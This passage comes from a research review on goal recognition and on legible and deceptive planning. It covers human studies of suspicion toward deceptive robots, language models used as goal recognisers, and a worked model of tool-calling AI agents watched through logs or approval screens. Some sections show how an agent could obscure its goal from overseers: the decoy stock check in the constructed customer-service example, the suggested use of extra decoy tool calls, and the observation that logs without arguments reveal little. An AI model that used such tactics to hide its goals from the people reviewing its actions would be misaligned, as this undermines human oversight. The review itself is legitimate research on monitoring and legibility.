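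| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Steps, optimal leader | Follower identifies the next prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | about 90 | about 113 | sooner with the legible leader |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 | sooner with the legible leader |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 | no difference |

On the 15 × 15 grid, the follower learned the target sooner but the team finished no faster, apparently because the detours took as much time as the earlier recognition saved. The researchers suggest that in a large space, a direct chase gives the prey less opportunity to cluster. They propose a leader that signals while the prey are spread out and switches to efficient pursuit when clusters start to form.

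The follower in these teams is a program that infers targets with Bayes' rule, so it interprets the leader's moves in much the same way as the leader's reward assumes. The roles are also fixed. Without a designated leader, each agent would have to decide whether a teammate's odd move was a signal, a mistake or a response to the agent's own last move.

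## Do people and language models infer goals as the planners assume?

In most of the tests described so far, the observer was a program that inferred goals in nearly the way the planner assumed. Fewer experiments have used people, and most of those test plans that hide a goal. Researchers have also begun to test language models as observers.

### When do people become suspicious?

In 2026, Masters and colleagues showed 30 people videos of agents in three planning domains. In a warehouse modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, a robot is supposed to push boxes into storage areas but might steal them by pushing them through a doorway. In a hospital, a robot is supposed to drive to a charging point but might sabotage an MRI scanner. In a delivery domain, trucks and planes carry three kinds of chemicals that can be made into explosives if all three reach the same place.

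Participants could press "Suspicious", which alerted security, and after that "Stop", which halted the agent. If they felt confident the agent meant no harm, they could press "Safe" instead. Each person watched 15 videos, five per domain, and the study produced 430 valid trials.

Each of the five videos in a domain showed a different kind of behaviour. One agent took an efficient route to a safe goal, and another took one to a dangerous goal. The deceptive agent went halfway to a dangerous goal, turned off towards a random place as if that were its destination, and repeated this until it was so close that the dangerous goal inevitably looked the most likely. Masters and colleagues call this "shoe-tying", after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following someone. The obfuscating agent kept a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable under the current-state rule.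 The loitering agent went straight towards a dangerous goal and then moved about at random nearby.

| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Steps before suspicion | Distance to nearest dangerous goal at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Efficient, dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
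| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Deception delayed suspicion but rarely prevented it. People took almost twice as many steps to mark a deceptive agent as a direct one, but marked nearly the same share of both. The step counts include only trials in which someone pressed the button, so they leave out the 12% of deceptive agents that never aroused suspicion.

The delay is hard to interpret because deceptive plans are also longer. If people always became suspicious three-quarters of the way through a plan, they would do so after more steps in a longer plan, even if it did not mislead them. Masters and colleagues write in one place that the effect of behaviour remained when they divided the step counts by plan length, and in another that it did not (p = 0.687). The test statistic reported with that p-value would normally give a p far below 0.001, so at least one of the two numbers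 must be wrong.

The other averages don't settle whether deception delayed suspicion relative to plan length. The paper gives the time between "Suspicious" and "Stop" both in actions and as a share of the plan, which implies plans of roughly 42 actions for deceptive agents and 21 for direct ones. On those figures, suspicion came after 72% of a deceptive plan and 77% of a direct one, so deception did not delay it. But a direct agent that has taken 16.2 steps and is still 14.7 steps from the nearest dangerous goal must have a plan of about 31 steps or more. Suspicion would then have come near the halfway point of a direct plan, and deception would have delayed it.

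The distances are better evidence, because they don't grow with the length of the plan. Deceptive and obfuscating agents got about three steps closer to a dangerous goal before anyone marked them, and the difference was significant when Masters and colleagues combined the two (p = 0.0002). Slow reactions can't explain the difference, because a direct agent moves further towards its goal than a detouring one while the viewer decides. The distances vary widely, though, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 steps for these two behaviours.

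The participants also had good reason to suspect the agents. The researchers told them that the agents knew they might be watched and, in the two robot domains, that someone might have manipulated some of the robots into stealing or sabotage. In four of the five behaviours, the agent was heading for a dangerous goal. People marked 23% of the harmless, efficient agents as suspicious and pressed "Safe" for only 53% of them. Someone who saw a delivery robot in an ordinary hospital corridor would presumably be slower to suspect it.

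The study supports the idea that a goal-recognition model can generate behaviour that people find harder to judge. It is a weaker test of the model's probabilities, because the button recorded whether people thought something was wrong, not which goal they thought the agent was pursuing, and the analysis compares types of behaviour rather than the posterior at each press. The loitering result comes closest to showing doubt about the goal. After marking a loitering agent, people watched an average of 8.2 more actions before stopping it, compared with 2.5 for a direct approach and 4.4 for deception.

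People's suspicion can depend heavily on what they recognise as a sign of danger. In an early version of the delivery domain, the dangerous goal was to bring identical chemicals together, and participants stopped the agent as soon as it picked up two packages of the same kind. The researchers changed the goal to one package of each kind, so that an agent could handle similar packages without revealing its goal. Even so, people became suspicious after 17.3 steps, compared with 27.8 in the warehouse, although the delivery plans were longer. They were also much more likely to suspect harmless agents in the delivery domain.

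None of the agents tried to make its goal clear. A natural sixth behaviour would have been for a robot to take a slightly longer route to show that it was heading for the charging point and not the scanner.

### Guessing where a deceptive path leads

Other experiments asked people directly where an agent was going. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, built a planner that misleads an observer who follows this rule:

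```
P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp( V_G(current state) − V_G(start) )
```

V_G rises as the remaining cost to G falls. This closely resembles the current-state rule with exponential weights, except that V_G accounts for every route to the goal, not only the lowest-cost one. Each state on the path incurs a penalty of 1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely false goal). The penalty is close to 0 when the observer is sure of a false goal and close to 2 when the observer is sure of the true one. A linear program finds the behaviour that reaches the true goal with the lowest expected total penalty.

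In the first study, 320 people each saw part of one path on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The path came from the new planner, the older method of visiting the false goal first, a robot-motion method that improves a path by small local changes, or a planner that took the shortest route. Paths from the new planner led to wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as paths from the robot-motion method. Halfway along the path, both the new planner and the older method still misled people.

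The second study, with 240 people, used a map with four possible goals. The method that visits a false goal before the true one chose the false goal nearest the true goal. This false goal was on the shortest route to the true one, so the method's path was the same as one not meant to mislead. The new planner misled people significantly more often than this method. It did no better than the robot-motion method when the researchers counted only people's first guesses, but it did better when they also counted second guesses.

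Each study used a single map and one path per method, so the ranking may depend on where the obstacles and goals were. The false-goal method did well on one map and was useless on the other. (The degrees of freedom printed for the first study match the design of the second, which had three methods and 240 people.) The results show that paths planned against this observer can fool people, but Savas and colleagues did not compare people's guesses with the probabilities the rule predicts.

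*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) comes closer to that comparison. Its 69 participants judged where agents were heading on maps with three or five possible goals, after seeing 25%, 50% or 75% of a path. The study also ran a recognition program, which compares an agent's behaviour with optimal behaviour, on paths from the same maps. Some agents were honest and took the best route, while the others either kept several goals plausible or behaved somewhat irrationally.

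People were less accurate than the program overall, even for honest agents. After seeing the first quarter of a path, they did little better than chance. Deceptive agents still fooled them on average at the 75% mark, when the program had begun to favour the true goal. A planner that uses the program as its observer model would therefore underestimate how long people take to recognise the goal of an honest path and how long a deceptive path keeps fooling them.

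The researchers also told the participants that the agent might be trying to hide its destination, whereas the program assumed an honest agent. Early in an honest path, people on average rated a false goal above the true one, which the program never did. The paper suggests that they suspected a trick and thought an agent going straight towards one place was heading somewhere else. If so, an observer who expects deception can misread an honest signal, and the usual rules cannot represent this. The participants also had little incentive to be accurate, because they earned four dollars for the whole set of tasks however well they did.

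### A legible detour that people misread

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* reports one of the few tests of a legible plan with people. Participants watched an office robot that could go forward, left or right, but never backward or to a cell it had already visited. The instructions named two possible goals, fetching coffee and fetching mail. One group saw the robot take a detour so far to the side that it could no longer reach the mail. If those are the only two goals, the detour proves that its goal is the coffee. Another group saw it take the expected route to the coffee.

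The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the rules. For the expected route, 28 of the remaining 31 people correctly answered coffee. For the detour, 27 of the remaining 30 answered that the robot wanted neither the coffee nor the mail.

The instructions had mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture also showed a plant and a waste bin, so people had no reason to conclude that a robot moving away from the mail must be going to get coffee. The study had no group that saw the same detour with only two goals allowed, so it can't separate the effect of the open list of goals from the effect of the odd route. Each path also headed toward one of the unexplained objects, and some people may have thought the robot was going to empty the bin.

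The paper explains the result by adding a hypothesis to its model, under which the agent could be doing anything and all its actions are equally likely. We can apply this model to the small grid, with A at (−2,4), B at (2,4) and the start at (0,0). Suppose the observer gives A and B a prior of 0.45 each and "something else" 0.10, and expects an actor with a known goal to favour efficient moves, with β = 1. The actor wants to signal A and keeps stepping left.

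| Steps left | P(A) if only A and B are possible | P(A) with "something else" | P(something else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

The first two steps are on a shortest route to A, and they work as a signal in both versions. The third step goes past A. With a closed list of goals, this doesn't weaken the signal, because a wasteful route to A remains far more likely than an even more wasteful route to B. Once the observer allows for another explanation, every further step weakens the signal. A planner that assumes a closed list may therefore choose the kind of detour that people fail to understand. The widest swing in Dragan and Srinivasa's moving-dot experiment had a similar effect.

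The paper adds that people who know a robot is trying to be clear may forgive a detour more readily, because they can assume the robot is taking it to communicate. The planner would then need to model what the observer believes about the planner's intentions, which makes the problem much harder.

Studies of robot motion also suggest that legible planning helps people infer goals only modestly. In *Legibot* (2024), people who had seen only the early parts of a service robot's path guessed its goal correctly more often when a legible planner had chosen the path, but this advantage disappeared by the third and final part. The legible paths also fell short of the study's threshold for high legibility. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared several mathematical models of legible motion with people's judgements of the same trajectories and found that some fitted much better than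 others. The viewing angle affected how legible a trajectory was, but only one model accounted for it.

### Do people compare the costs of plans?

People who fail to understand a signal can still reason roughly as the planners assume when an agent is just doing its task. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, using pictures of block structures with 60 people. In some trials, participants saw an initial arrangement and a first action, and judged which of two final arrangements the agent wanted. In others, they saw the initial and final arrangements and judged which of two first actions the agent had taken.

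The researchers compared participants' answers with a planning model that shares two assumptions with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 rule: a plan's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, and each option's best plan represents all the plans for that option. The model's preference for an option is the probability of that option's best plan divided by the sum of the best-plan probabilities for both options. These preferences correlated closely with people's average preferences (r = 0.88). Participants also tended to answer faster when the difference between the options was larger in the model (r = −0.54).

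The model needed some physics to achieve this fit. In one trial, the agent picks up a block that supports others, and the others fall where the agent wants them, so one action replaces several. A version of the planner without gravity matched people significantly less well, and so did simple measures of how far the blocks had to move. ChatGPT 5.0, which received the same tasks as images, also did worse than the full model.

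The standard blocks world would get this trial wrong in another way, because it doesn't allow the hand to pick up a block that has anything on top of it, so an observer model built on that domain would assign the action no sensible cost. Shah and colleagues measured cost as the kinetic energy of the agent's movements, which matched people better than the number of actions did, although their model still outperformed the alternatives when cost was the number of actions.

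This is the best evidence in these studies that people infer goals by comparing plan costs. However, it covers only 17 distinct problems, and the agent had no reason to signal or hide anything. The experiment also gave people two candidate goals for each problem, so it doesn't test what happens when they can imagine others.

### Language models as goal recognisers

A planner's observer may also be a language model, such as one that monitors another program. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models recognise goals without training or worked examples for the task. The prompt gave each model the planning domain in PDDL, the initial state, the candidate goals and a list of observed actions. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and return the highest-scoring goal or goals.

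The test used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with the complete plan. The problems came from four domains: the blocks world, Campus (student activities), Driverlog (transport), and one in which robots move containers at a dock. Each problem had about 14 candidate goals on average. The comparison method counts landmarks.

*Accuracy* is the share of problems in which the recogniser included the true goal among those it returned. *Precision* on each problem is 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 if it isn't.

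| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Goals returned | Precision | Accuracy, all actions seen | Goals returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 1.3 | 39% | 99% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 4.9 | 28% | 97% | 1.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 4.6 | 15% | 79% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4.1 | 16% | 45% | 1.8 | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 0.1 | 3% | 25% | 0.3 | 24% |

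Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a recogniser that always returned every candidate goal would score 100%. In Campus, where each problem has two candidate goals, GPT-4o was 100% accurate even when given only 10% of the actions. But it returned an average of 1.9 goals, and its precision was 53%, about what it would get by always naming both. Given 10% of the actions in all four domains, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than the landmark method, but only because it named more than three times as many goals.

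The number of goals listed also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% when it saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%, even though its precision rose from 15% to 22%. It listed 2.0 goals on average instead of 4.6, dropping some correct goals along with incorrect ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32% at the same point.

Gusmão and colleagues take GPT-4o's flat accuracy as a sign that it relied on general knowledge rather than the growing evidence. This seems somewhat too harsh. Picking 4.1 of 14.5 goals at random would include the true one about 28% of the time, and picking 1.8 of 14.1 would include it about 13% of the time. Relative to chance, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from roughly 1.5 times to 3.5 times, so it gained something from the extra actions. It still did poorly with the complete plan, missing the true goal in 55% of these problems, even though a recogniser that has seen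 every action only needs to work out the final state and check which goal holds there.

Domain size greatly affected some models' accuracy. In the dock domain, where complete plans have about 52 actions, GPT-5.4 identified the goal in 54% of problems when every action was visible, and GPT-4o did so in 25%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer, reached 93%, the same as the landmark method.

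### Errors in the models' answers

Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations for their scores in the blocks world. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case, it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. In another, it named the facts that separated the candidates and then gave them all the same score. GPT-4o also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list, and all the models attended less to goals in the middle.

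GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing actions. From two observed actions, it correctly inferred that block P must be on block A, and it chose the only candidate that included this. But it often settled on an answer too early. In one problem with 30% of the actions visible, it narrowed the candidates to four, including the right one, and then picked a wrong one. Given a complete plan, it once inferred a final tower of ten blocks that was entirely wrong.

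GPT-OSS-20B usually applied the observed actions one after another and counted how many facts of each goal held in the resulting state. This works well with a complete plan, but when actions were missing, the model sometimes treated an intermediate state as the final one. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing, so its average number of returned goals is below one. In one problem, it labelled the observed actions impossible and stopped.

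That last error arose partly because the prompt included no warning that some actions might be missing. If a hand puts down a block that it never picked up, the sequence is impossible unless the reader assumes a missing action. The landmark method allows for missing actions by design, so the comparison favoured it.

The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order so that the explanation could not influence the scores, but as a result the explanations may not describe how the model arrived at them. The order may also have put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200, and the scores and explanation would have taken up much of that. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have done little reasoning before it answered. This could explain why a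 much smaller model beat it, and GPT-5.4 might do considerably better if it had more room to reason first.

Language models may score higher now, since the paper dates from May 2026 and much stronger models have appeared since. More capable models, or more reasoning, could well remove the errors in tracking a long series of actions.

The test does not measure how well a language model would read a legible plan. It removed actions at random from the whole plan, so the 10% that a model was given could include the last step, while a legible planner is designed around what the observer concludes from the first few. All the domains also used ordinary names such as "truck" and "block". Earlier work found that language models plan much worse when such names are replaced with meaningless ones, and Gusmão and colleagues leave the same test for goal recognition to future work. If recognition also depends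 on names, a language model could interpret two plans with identical structure and costs differently, which none of the cost-based rules would predict.

A planner could use the language model as its observer model by prompting it to infer the goal from each opening of a plan, but this would be slow. At GPT-5.4's average of 16 seconds and two cents per problem, scoring every opening of 200 plans with 15 actions each would take 3,000 calls. These would cost about 60 dollars, and running them one at a time would take about 13 hours.

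Other researchers have combined language models with planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) adds inverse planning to a language model, inferring a goal from how likely the observed actions would be under each candidate. On 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for objects, this was more accurate overall than the other text-based models in the comparison. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model on a planner's estimates of how likely each action is. In its grid world, a person carries one coloured block towards another, and the model has to infer from part of the path which two blocks the person wants to join. An observer trained this way should come closer to what a legible planner assumes, because it learned from the same kind of calculation.

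## How would a tool-calling agent be modelled as a legible planner?

Gusmão and colleagues tested language models as observers, but a language model can also be the actor. A *tool call* is a request by a language-model agent to run a software function, such as one that searches files or sends an email. A series of tool calls closely resembles a plan, and anyone who reads the agent's log or approves its actions is in the observer's position.

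As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a legible planner that chooses tool calls, or a planning-based goal recogniser that takes them as input. Persiani and Hellström's planner comes closest because it accepts any PDDL domain, but they tested it only on standard planning domains. Newer work on legible actions concerns robots. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), for example, compares the probability of a robot's action under the goal the robot has inferred for its user with its probability under the alternative goal most easily confused with it. Most of the parts for a legible tool-calling planner exist, though, because researchers have turned tool interfaces into planning domains for other reasons.

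### Tools as actions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software, gives each tool a unique name and a schema that describes its inputs. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses MCP to turn the four blocks-world actions into tools. Each tool's description states its preconditions, effects and required inputs, so a language model can build towers by calling "pick up" and "stack". Modelling a tool-calling agent as a planner requires the reverse step of turning the tools into a planning domain.

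| Planning term | In a tool-calling agent | Example from customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A call to one tool | Ship a replacement |
| Precondition | A required input, a permission or a business rule | An open order, the right to ship, a completed stock check |
| Effect | A changed record, or information the agent now has | The order has a replacement on its way |
| Cost | Time, money or risk | Shipping costs more than reading a record |
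| Candidate goals | The requests the user might have made | Refund, replacement, account closure |
| Sensor model | What the log or approval screen shows | Tool names without arguments |

In PDDL, the shipping tool could look like this, with `?o` for the order and `?i` for the item:

```
(:action ship-replacement
  :parameters (?o ?i)
  :precondition (and (order-open ?o) (stock-checked ?i) (may-ship))
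  :effect (replacement-sent ?o ?i))
```

`may-ship` is a fact that represents a permission. If the agent doesn't have this permission and can't obtain it, no plan can achieve the replacement goal, and an observer who knows this can remove that goal from the list of possible goals.

A read-only call, such as looking up a customer, changes no record. In a domain that describes only records, the call would therefore have no effect, and no efficient plan would include it. The domain also has to describe what the agent has found out. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* with facts that mark a value as available. A lookup tool makes the customer number available, and another tool can then require it.

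Classical planning also assumes that the agent knows what each call will do. But an agent can't know before it checks the stock whether an item has sold out. *MCP-Bench* (2025) therefore describes tool use as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent learns about the state from the results of its calls. The example below keeps the simpler classical assumption.

### A constructed customer-service example

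Suppose that a customer-service agent handles three kinds of request. This example is constructed for illustration and does not describe a deployed system.

```
refund:   look up customer, open order, refund              (3 calls)
replace:  look up customer, open order, check stock, ship   (4 calls)
close:    look up customer, open settings, close account    (3 calls)
```

Every call costs 1, and the observer initially thinks the three requests are equally likely. The customer has already named the product, so the agent can check stock first. The other calls have to come in the order shown.

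The observer sees every call and applies the current-state rule with exponential weights, which compares the remaining cost of each goal with its original cost. With unit costs, the weight of a goal is e (about 2.72) raised to the number of its calls that the agent has already made. The probability of "replace" is its weight divided by the sum of all three:

```
Usual order     refund  replace  close   P(replace)
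look up          e^1     e^1     e^1      2.72 /  8.15 = 0.33
open order       e^2     e^2     e^1      7.39 / 17.50 = 0.42
check stock      e^2     e^3     e^1     20.09 / 30.19 = 0.67
ship             e^2     e^4     e^1     54.60 / 64.71 = 0.84

Stock first     refund  replace  close   P(replace)
check stock      e^0     e^1     e^0      2.72 /  4.72 = 0.58
look up          e^1     e^2     e^1      7.39 / 12.83 = 0.58
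open order       e^2     e^3     e^1     20.09 / 30.19 = 0.67
ship             e^2     e^4     e^1     54.60 / 64.71 = 0.84
```

Both orders take four calls, so disclosing the goal earlier adds no calls. Checking stock first raises the average probability of the true goal from 0.57 to 0.67. MacNally and colleagues' condition requires the true goal's probability to exceed every other goal's by one third when there are three candidates. The agent meets this condition after one call if it checks stock first, and after three in the usual order.

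The probability of "replace" stops at 0.84 even after the replacement has shipped, because the observer doesn't know that the agent has finished and the rule still allows for an agent whose goal is a refund and who has wasted two calls. If the domain's effects make a refund impossible once a replacement ships, the refund has no remaining plan, its weight drops to zero, and the probability of "replace" rises to 54.60 / 57.32, or 0.95.

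An agent that wanted to hide a replacement would keep to the usual order, which leaves "refund" and "replace" tied for two calls. An agent with a refund to issue could hide its goal better by checking stock first as a decoy. This would add one call but keep the probability of a refund at 0.21, 0.21 and 0.24 until the refund itself, which would raise it to only 0.47.

### Why shared lookups reveal so little

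All three requests begin with the customer lookup, so that call multiplies every weight by e. The factor cancels when the observer divides by the sum, so the probabilities don't change. The same is true of any number of shared calls. If every request required ten lookups before the first distinctive step, an agent working in the usual order would leave the observer's probability at 0.33 for all ten calls. An agent that checked stock first would hold it at 0.58 through all ten. Choosing a good order therefore matters more when the agent has many shared lookups to do.

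A lookup that none of the requests needs also leaves all the observer's weights unchanged, because it brings no goal any closer.

The unit costs in the example also make lookups look more informative than they may be. A software agent can usually read a record almost for free, so an unnecessary lookup is a small waste and weak evidence against a goal. If the stock check cost 0.1 instead of 1, making it first would raise the probability of "replace" only to 0.36:

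```
e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 1 + 1) = 1.11 / 3.11 = 0.36
```

High-cost calls have the opposite effect. If the designer sets the cost of shipping at 3 because a mistake is hard to undo, the probability after shipping rises from 0.84 to 0.98, since an agent is unlikely to take such a risk while pursuing another goal. The earlier values don't change, so the observer gets this evidence only when the agent ships, which may be too late to intervene.

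### What an observer learns from names without arguments

The calculation above used only tool names, which are enough in this example to separate the three kinds of request because each important step has its own tool. But if the customer has two orders, tool names don't show which one the agent will refund. A log that omits arguments is the same for both refunds, so if the two orders are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely to the end.

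Names reveal much less when the tools are general. Suppose the company offers the agent only `get_record` and `update_record`, and the arguments say which record to read or change. A replacement then appears in the log as three reads and an update, whichever order the agent chooses. The log fits several possible states, so assume that the observer gives each goal the cheapest plan that fits it. Two reads fit all three requests. A third read is useful for a replacement but wasted for the other two, which lowers each of their weights by a factor of e:

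```
P(replace) = 1 / (1 + e^-1 + e^-1) = 0.58
```

The final update adds nothing, since every request ends with one.

An approval screen may show fewer calls but more detail about each. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification advises client programs to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and to show the user a tool's inputs before the call. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that a tool from a trusted server might run without approval if the tool's developer has marked it read-only, while a tool marked destructive triggers a confirmation step. In the example, the approver would see only the request to ship, with the order and the item.

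| Call | Full log, usual order | Full log, stock first | General tool names only, either order | Approval of shipping only, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Checking stock first helps only the observer with the full log. The last two columns do not show the legible order, so a planner that ignored the sensor model would overestimate what the observer knows.

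Logs without arguments are common enough to matter. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used standard for recording what software does, recommends logging the name of each tool. Arguments and results are logged only if a developer switches them on, and the conventions warn that both may contain sensitive information.

### Evidence from real tool calls

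Several privacy studies have measured how much an observer learns from each part of a tool call. They use language models as observers and don't calculate plan costs, but they support the idea that general tool names carry little information.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, studied agents that save time by sending likely calls before they know whether they will need the results. The observer had to identify the sensitive topic behind a user's request. It succeeded on 3 of 9 tasks when it saw only the tool names, on 5 when it saw names and destinations, such as web addresses, and on all 9 when it saw names and arguments. In a larger test, hiding the tool names made no difference. The five tools were all lookups, such as web search and email search, so they resembled `get_record` more than the dedicated tools in the customer-service example. The study also shows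 that a read-only call can reveal a lot if its argument names the topic.

Shortening the arguments did little to hide the topic. A model that saw the first 20 characters or so of each argument value, the tool name and some details about how the system handled the call identified the topic 24% of the time, compared with 26% when it saw the full record. An observer that saw only network traffic identified it 4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

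In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether tool calls reveal lasting facts about the user, such as citizenship or religion. They built 1,000 synthetic users and recorded 4,000 tasks carried out with real tools.

| What the observer saw | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| No tool calls, only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
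| Tool descriptions and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, with results | 24.54% |
| The same, with arguments | 27.71% |
| The same, with arguments and results | 26.25% |

The observer did worse here when given names and order than when given nothing, perhaps because they led it to make poor guesses. These figures are weak evidence of how well an observer could infer the immediate goal, since a user's religion is irrelevant to most requests.

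*IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) came closer to goal recognition. The observer is the company that runs a tool, which sees the documentation, the arguments and the results, and uses a language model to reconstruct what the user asked for. For four of the six models tested, other language models judged that the reconstruction matched the request more than 83% of the time. When the observer couldn't see the arguments, the reconstructions became vaguer. For example, a question about the languages of Brazil was reconstructed as one about the languages of "a specific country". The share of names and places that the observer recovered fell by 18 to 20 percentage points.

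This observer writes down a goal in its own words, so it doesn't need a list of candidates. It also reads the complete series of calls, whereas legible planning requires knowing what an observer would conclude after the first one or two. Yao and colleagues suggest a defence, which they did not test, in which the agent sends extra requests to confuse the observer. For example, an agent that asks for advice on HIV medication could also ask for help with a popular-science article about HIV, so that the user looks like a medical professional. This is goal obfuscation by tool call, and like the decoy stock check, it requires extra calls.

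### Building the domain from tool descriptions

Writing preconditions and effects by hand is easy for seven tools but not for a thousand. Shrestha and colleagues compile them automatically from the tools' schemas, with required inputs as preconditions and outputs as effects. A language model then translates the user's request into goals, and an ordinary planner orders the calls.

Their domain records whether a value is available but not what it is. In one example, a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner returns five actions, because a single city lookup marks coordinates as available. The agent needs seven calls, because it has to look up both cities and both dates. A language model adds the missing two as it goes along. A legible planner that reused this domain would underestimate costs when a request involves several things of the same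 kind. It also couldn't distinguish between goals that differ only in their arguments, such as refunds for two different orders.

The results suggest that the compiled domains are good enough to guide an agent. One of the four benchmarks has 114 retail tasks in which a simulated customer asks to cancel, modify, return or exchange orders. With gpt-oss-20b, a small language model, an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 47.4% of these tasks, and an agent with the planner solved 61.4%. With GPT-5 mini, the share rose from 64.9% to 73.7%. However, these figures measure the whole system, and Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often the preconditions and effects were right. They acknowledge that matching inputs to outputs by name can miss a connection or add a false one.

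Schemas also leave out many business rules. On the retail tasks, the planning domain did not include the rule that an agent may cancel only pending orders. The tools enforced it by rejecting calls to cancel any other order. For another benchmark, Shrestha and colleagues wrote such rules by hand, for example that sending a message requires a mobile signal. With these rules, the planner scored 98.4 out of 100 on the tasks that depended on them, compared with 62.8 for the ordinary agent and 79.6 when that agent had the same rules in its instructions.

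If a tool's schema omits a rule, an observer can miss a signal of the agent's goal. Suppose the shipping tool takes an order and an item as arguments, but its schema doesn't mention the stock check. In the compiled domain, a replacement then takes three calls and the stock check serves no goal. When the agent checks stock first, an observer using this domain would assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, instead of 0.58, 0.58, 0.67 and 0.84.

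### Learning the domain from past calls

Records of earlier calls can supply rules that the schemas omit. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) had language models write a "contract" for each of 100 synthetic tools, listing its requirements, outputs, risk and, optionally, cost. The models were given different kinds of evidence, up to and including *traces*, which record the state before and after a call. Their contracts were then compared with known correct ones. The F1 score in the table combines the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are listed, and a perfect score is 1.

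| Evidence | F1, preconditions | F1, effects | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name, average of models | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Schema, average of models | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Documentation, average of models | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |
| Documentation and traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 74% |

The first three rows average over several models and the last two show the strongest ones, so the table overstates what traces add. Still, the main difference is in the effects, and Babu and Iyer give a plausible reason. According to its documentation, a calendar search returns a list of events, but the next tool needs the identifier of a particular event. The trace shows that the identifier is available after the search.

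They also checked whether the contracts pointed to the correct next tool in 283 steps of tasks with known solutions. Claude Opus 4.8's contracts did so in 84.1% of steps when it had only documentation, and in all of them when it had traces. The traces came mostly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so the perfect score may be partly because the model had already seen the same workflows. When agents used the learned contracts to decide which tool to offer next, they completed 98% of 102 tasks, compared with 99% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when they could choose from all 100 tools.

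Costs are probably the weakest part of such a domain. In the tests without traces, the models labelled a tool's risk correctly only 63% to 67% of the time on average. With traces, the preconditions and effects were nearly perfect, but about a quarter of the contracts still contained a mistake, possibly because of wrong risk labels. A tool filter can still work despite such errors, but the cost-based observer rules depend directly on costs, as the change from 0.84 to 0.98 for a riskier shipping call shows.

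Babu and Iyer's tools returned made-up results, and the models had to express every contract in a fixed vocabulary of facts. A company with real tools would first have to decide on such a vocabulary. The contracts list only what a call produces, not what it makes false, so they could not represent that shipping a replacement rules out a refund.

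## Where does the observer model fail for tool-calling agents?

The customer-service example is set up so that the observer model's assumptions hold. The agent has exactly one of three listed goals and wastes no calls, and the observer knows what each tool does and what it costs. Any of these assumptions can fail for a deployed agent, and some failures are much easier to fix than others.

### A goal that is not on the list

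Suppose the agent's goal is to export the customer's data, which is not among the observer's three candidate goals. The agent looks up the customer, opens the settings, runs the export and sends the file. The table gives the probabilities for this observer, except in the last column, which is for a second observer whose list also includes the export.

| Call | Refund | Replace | Close | Export, if listed |
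|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Open settings | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
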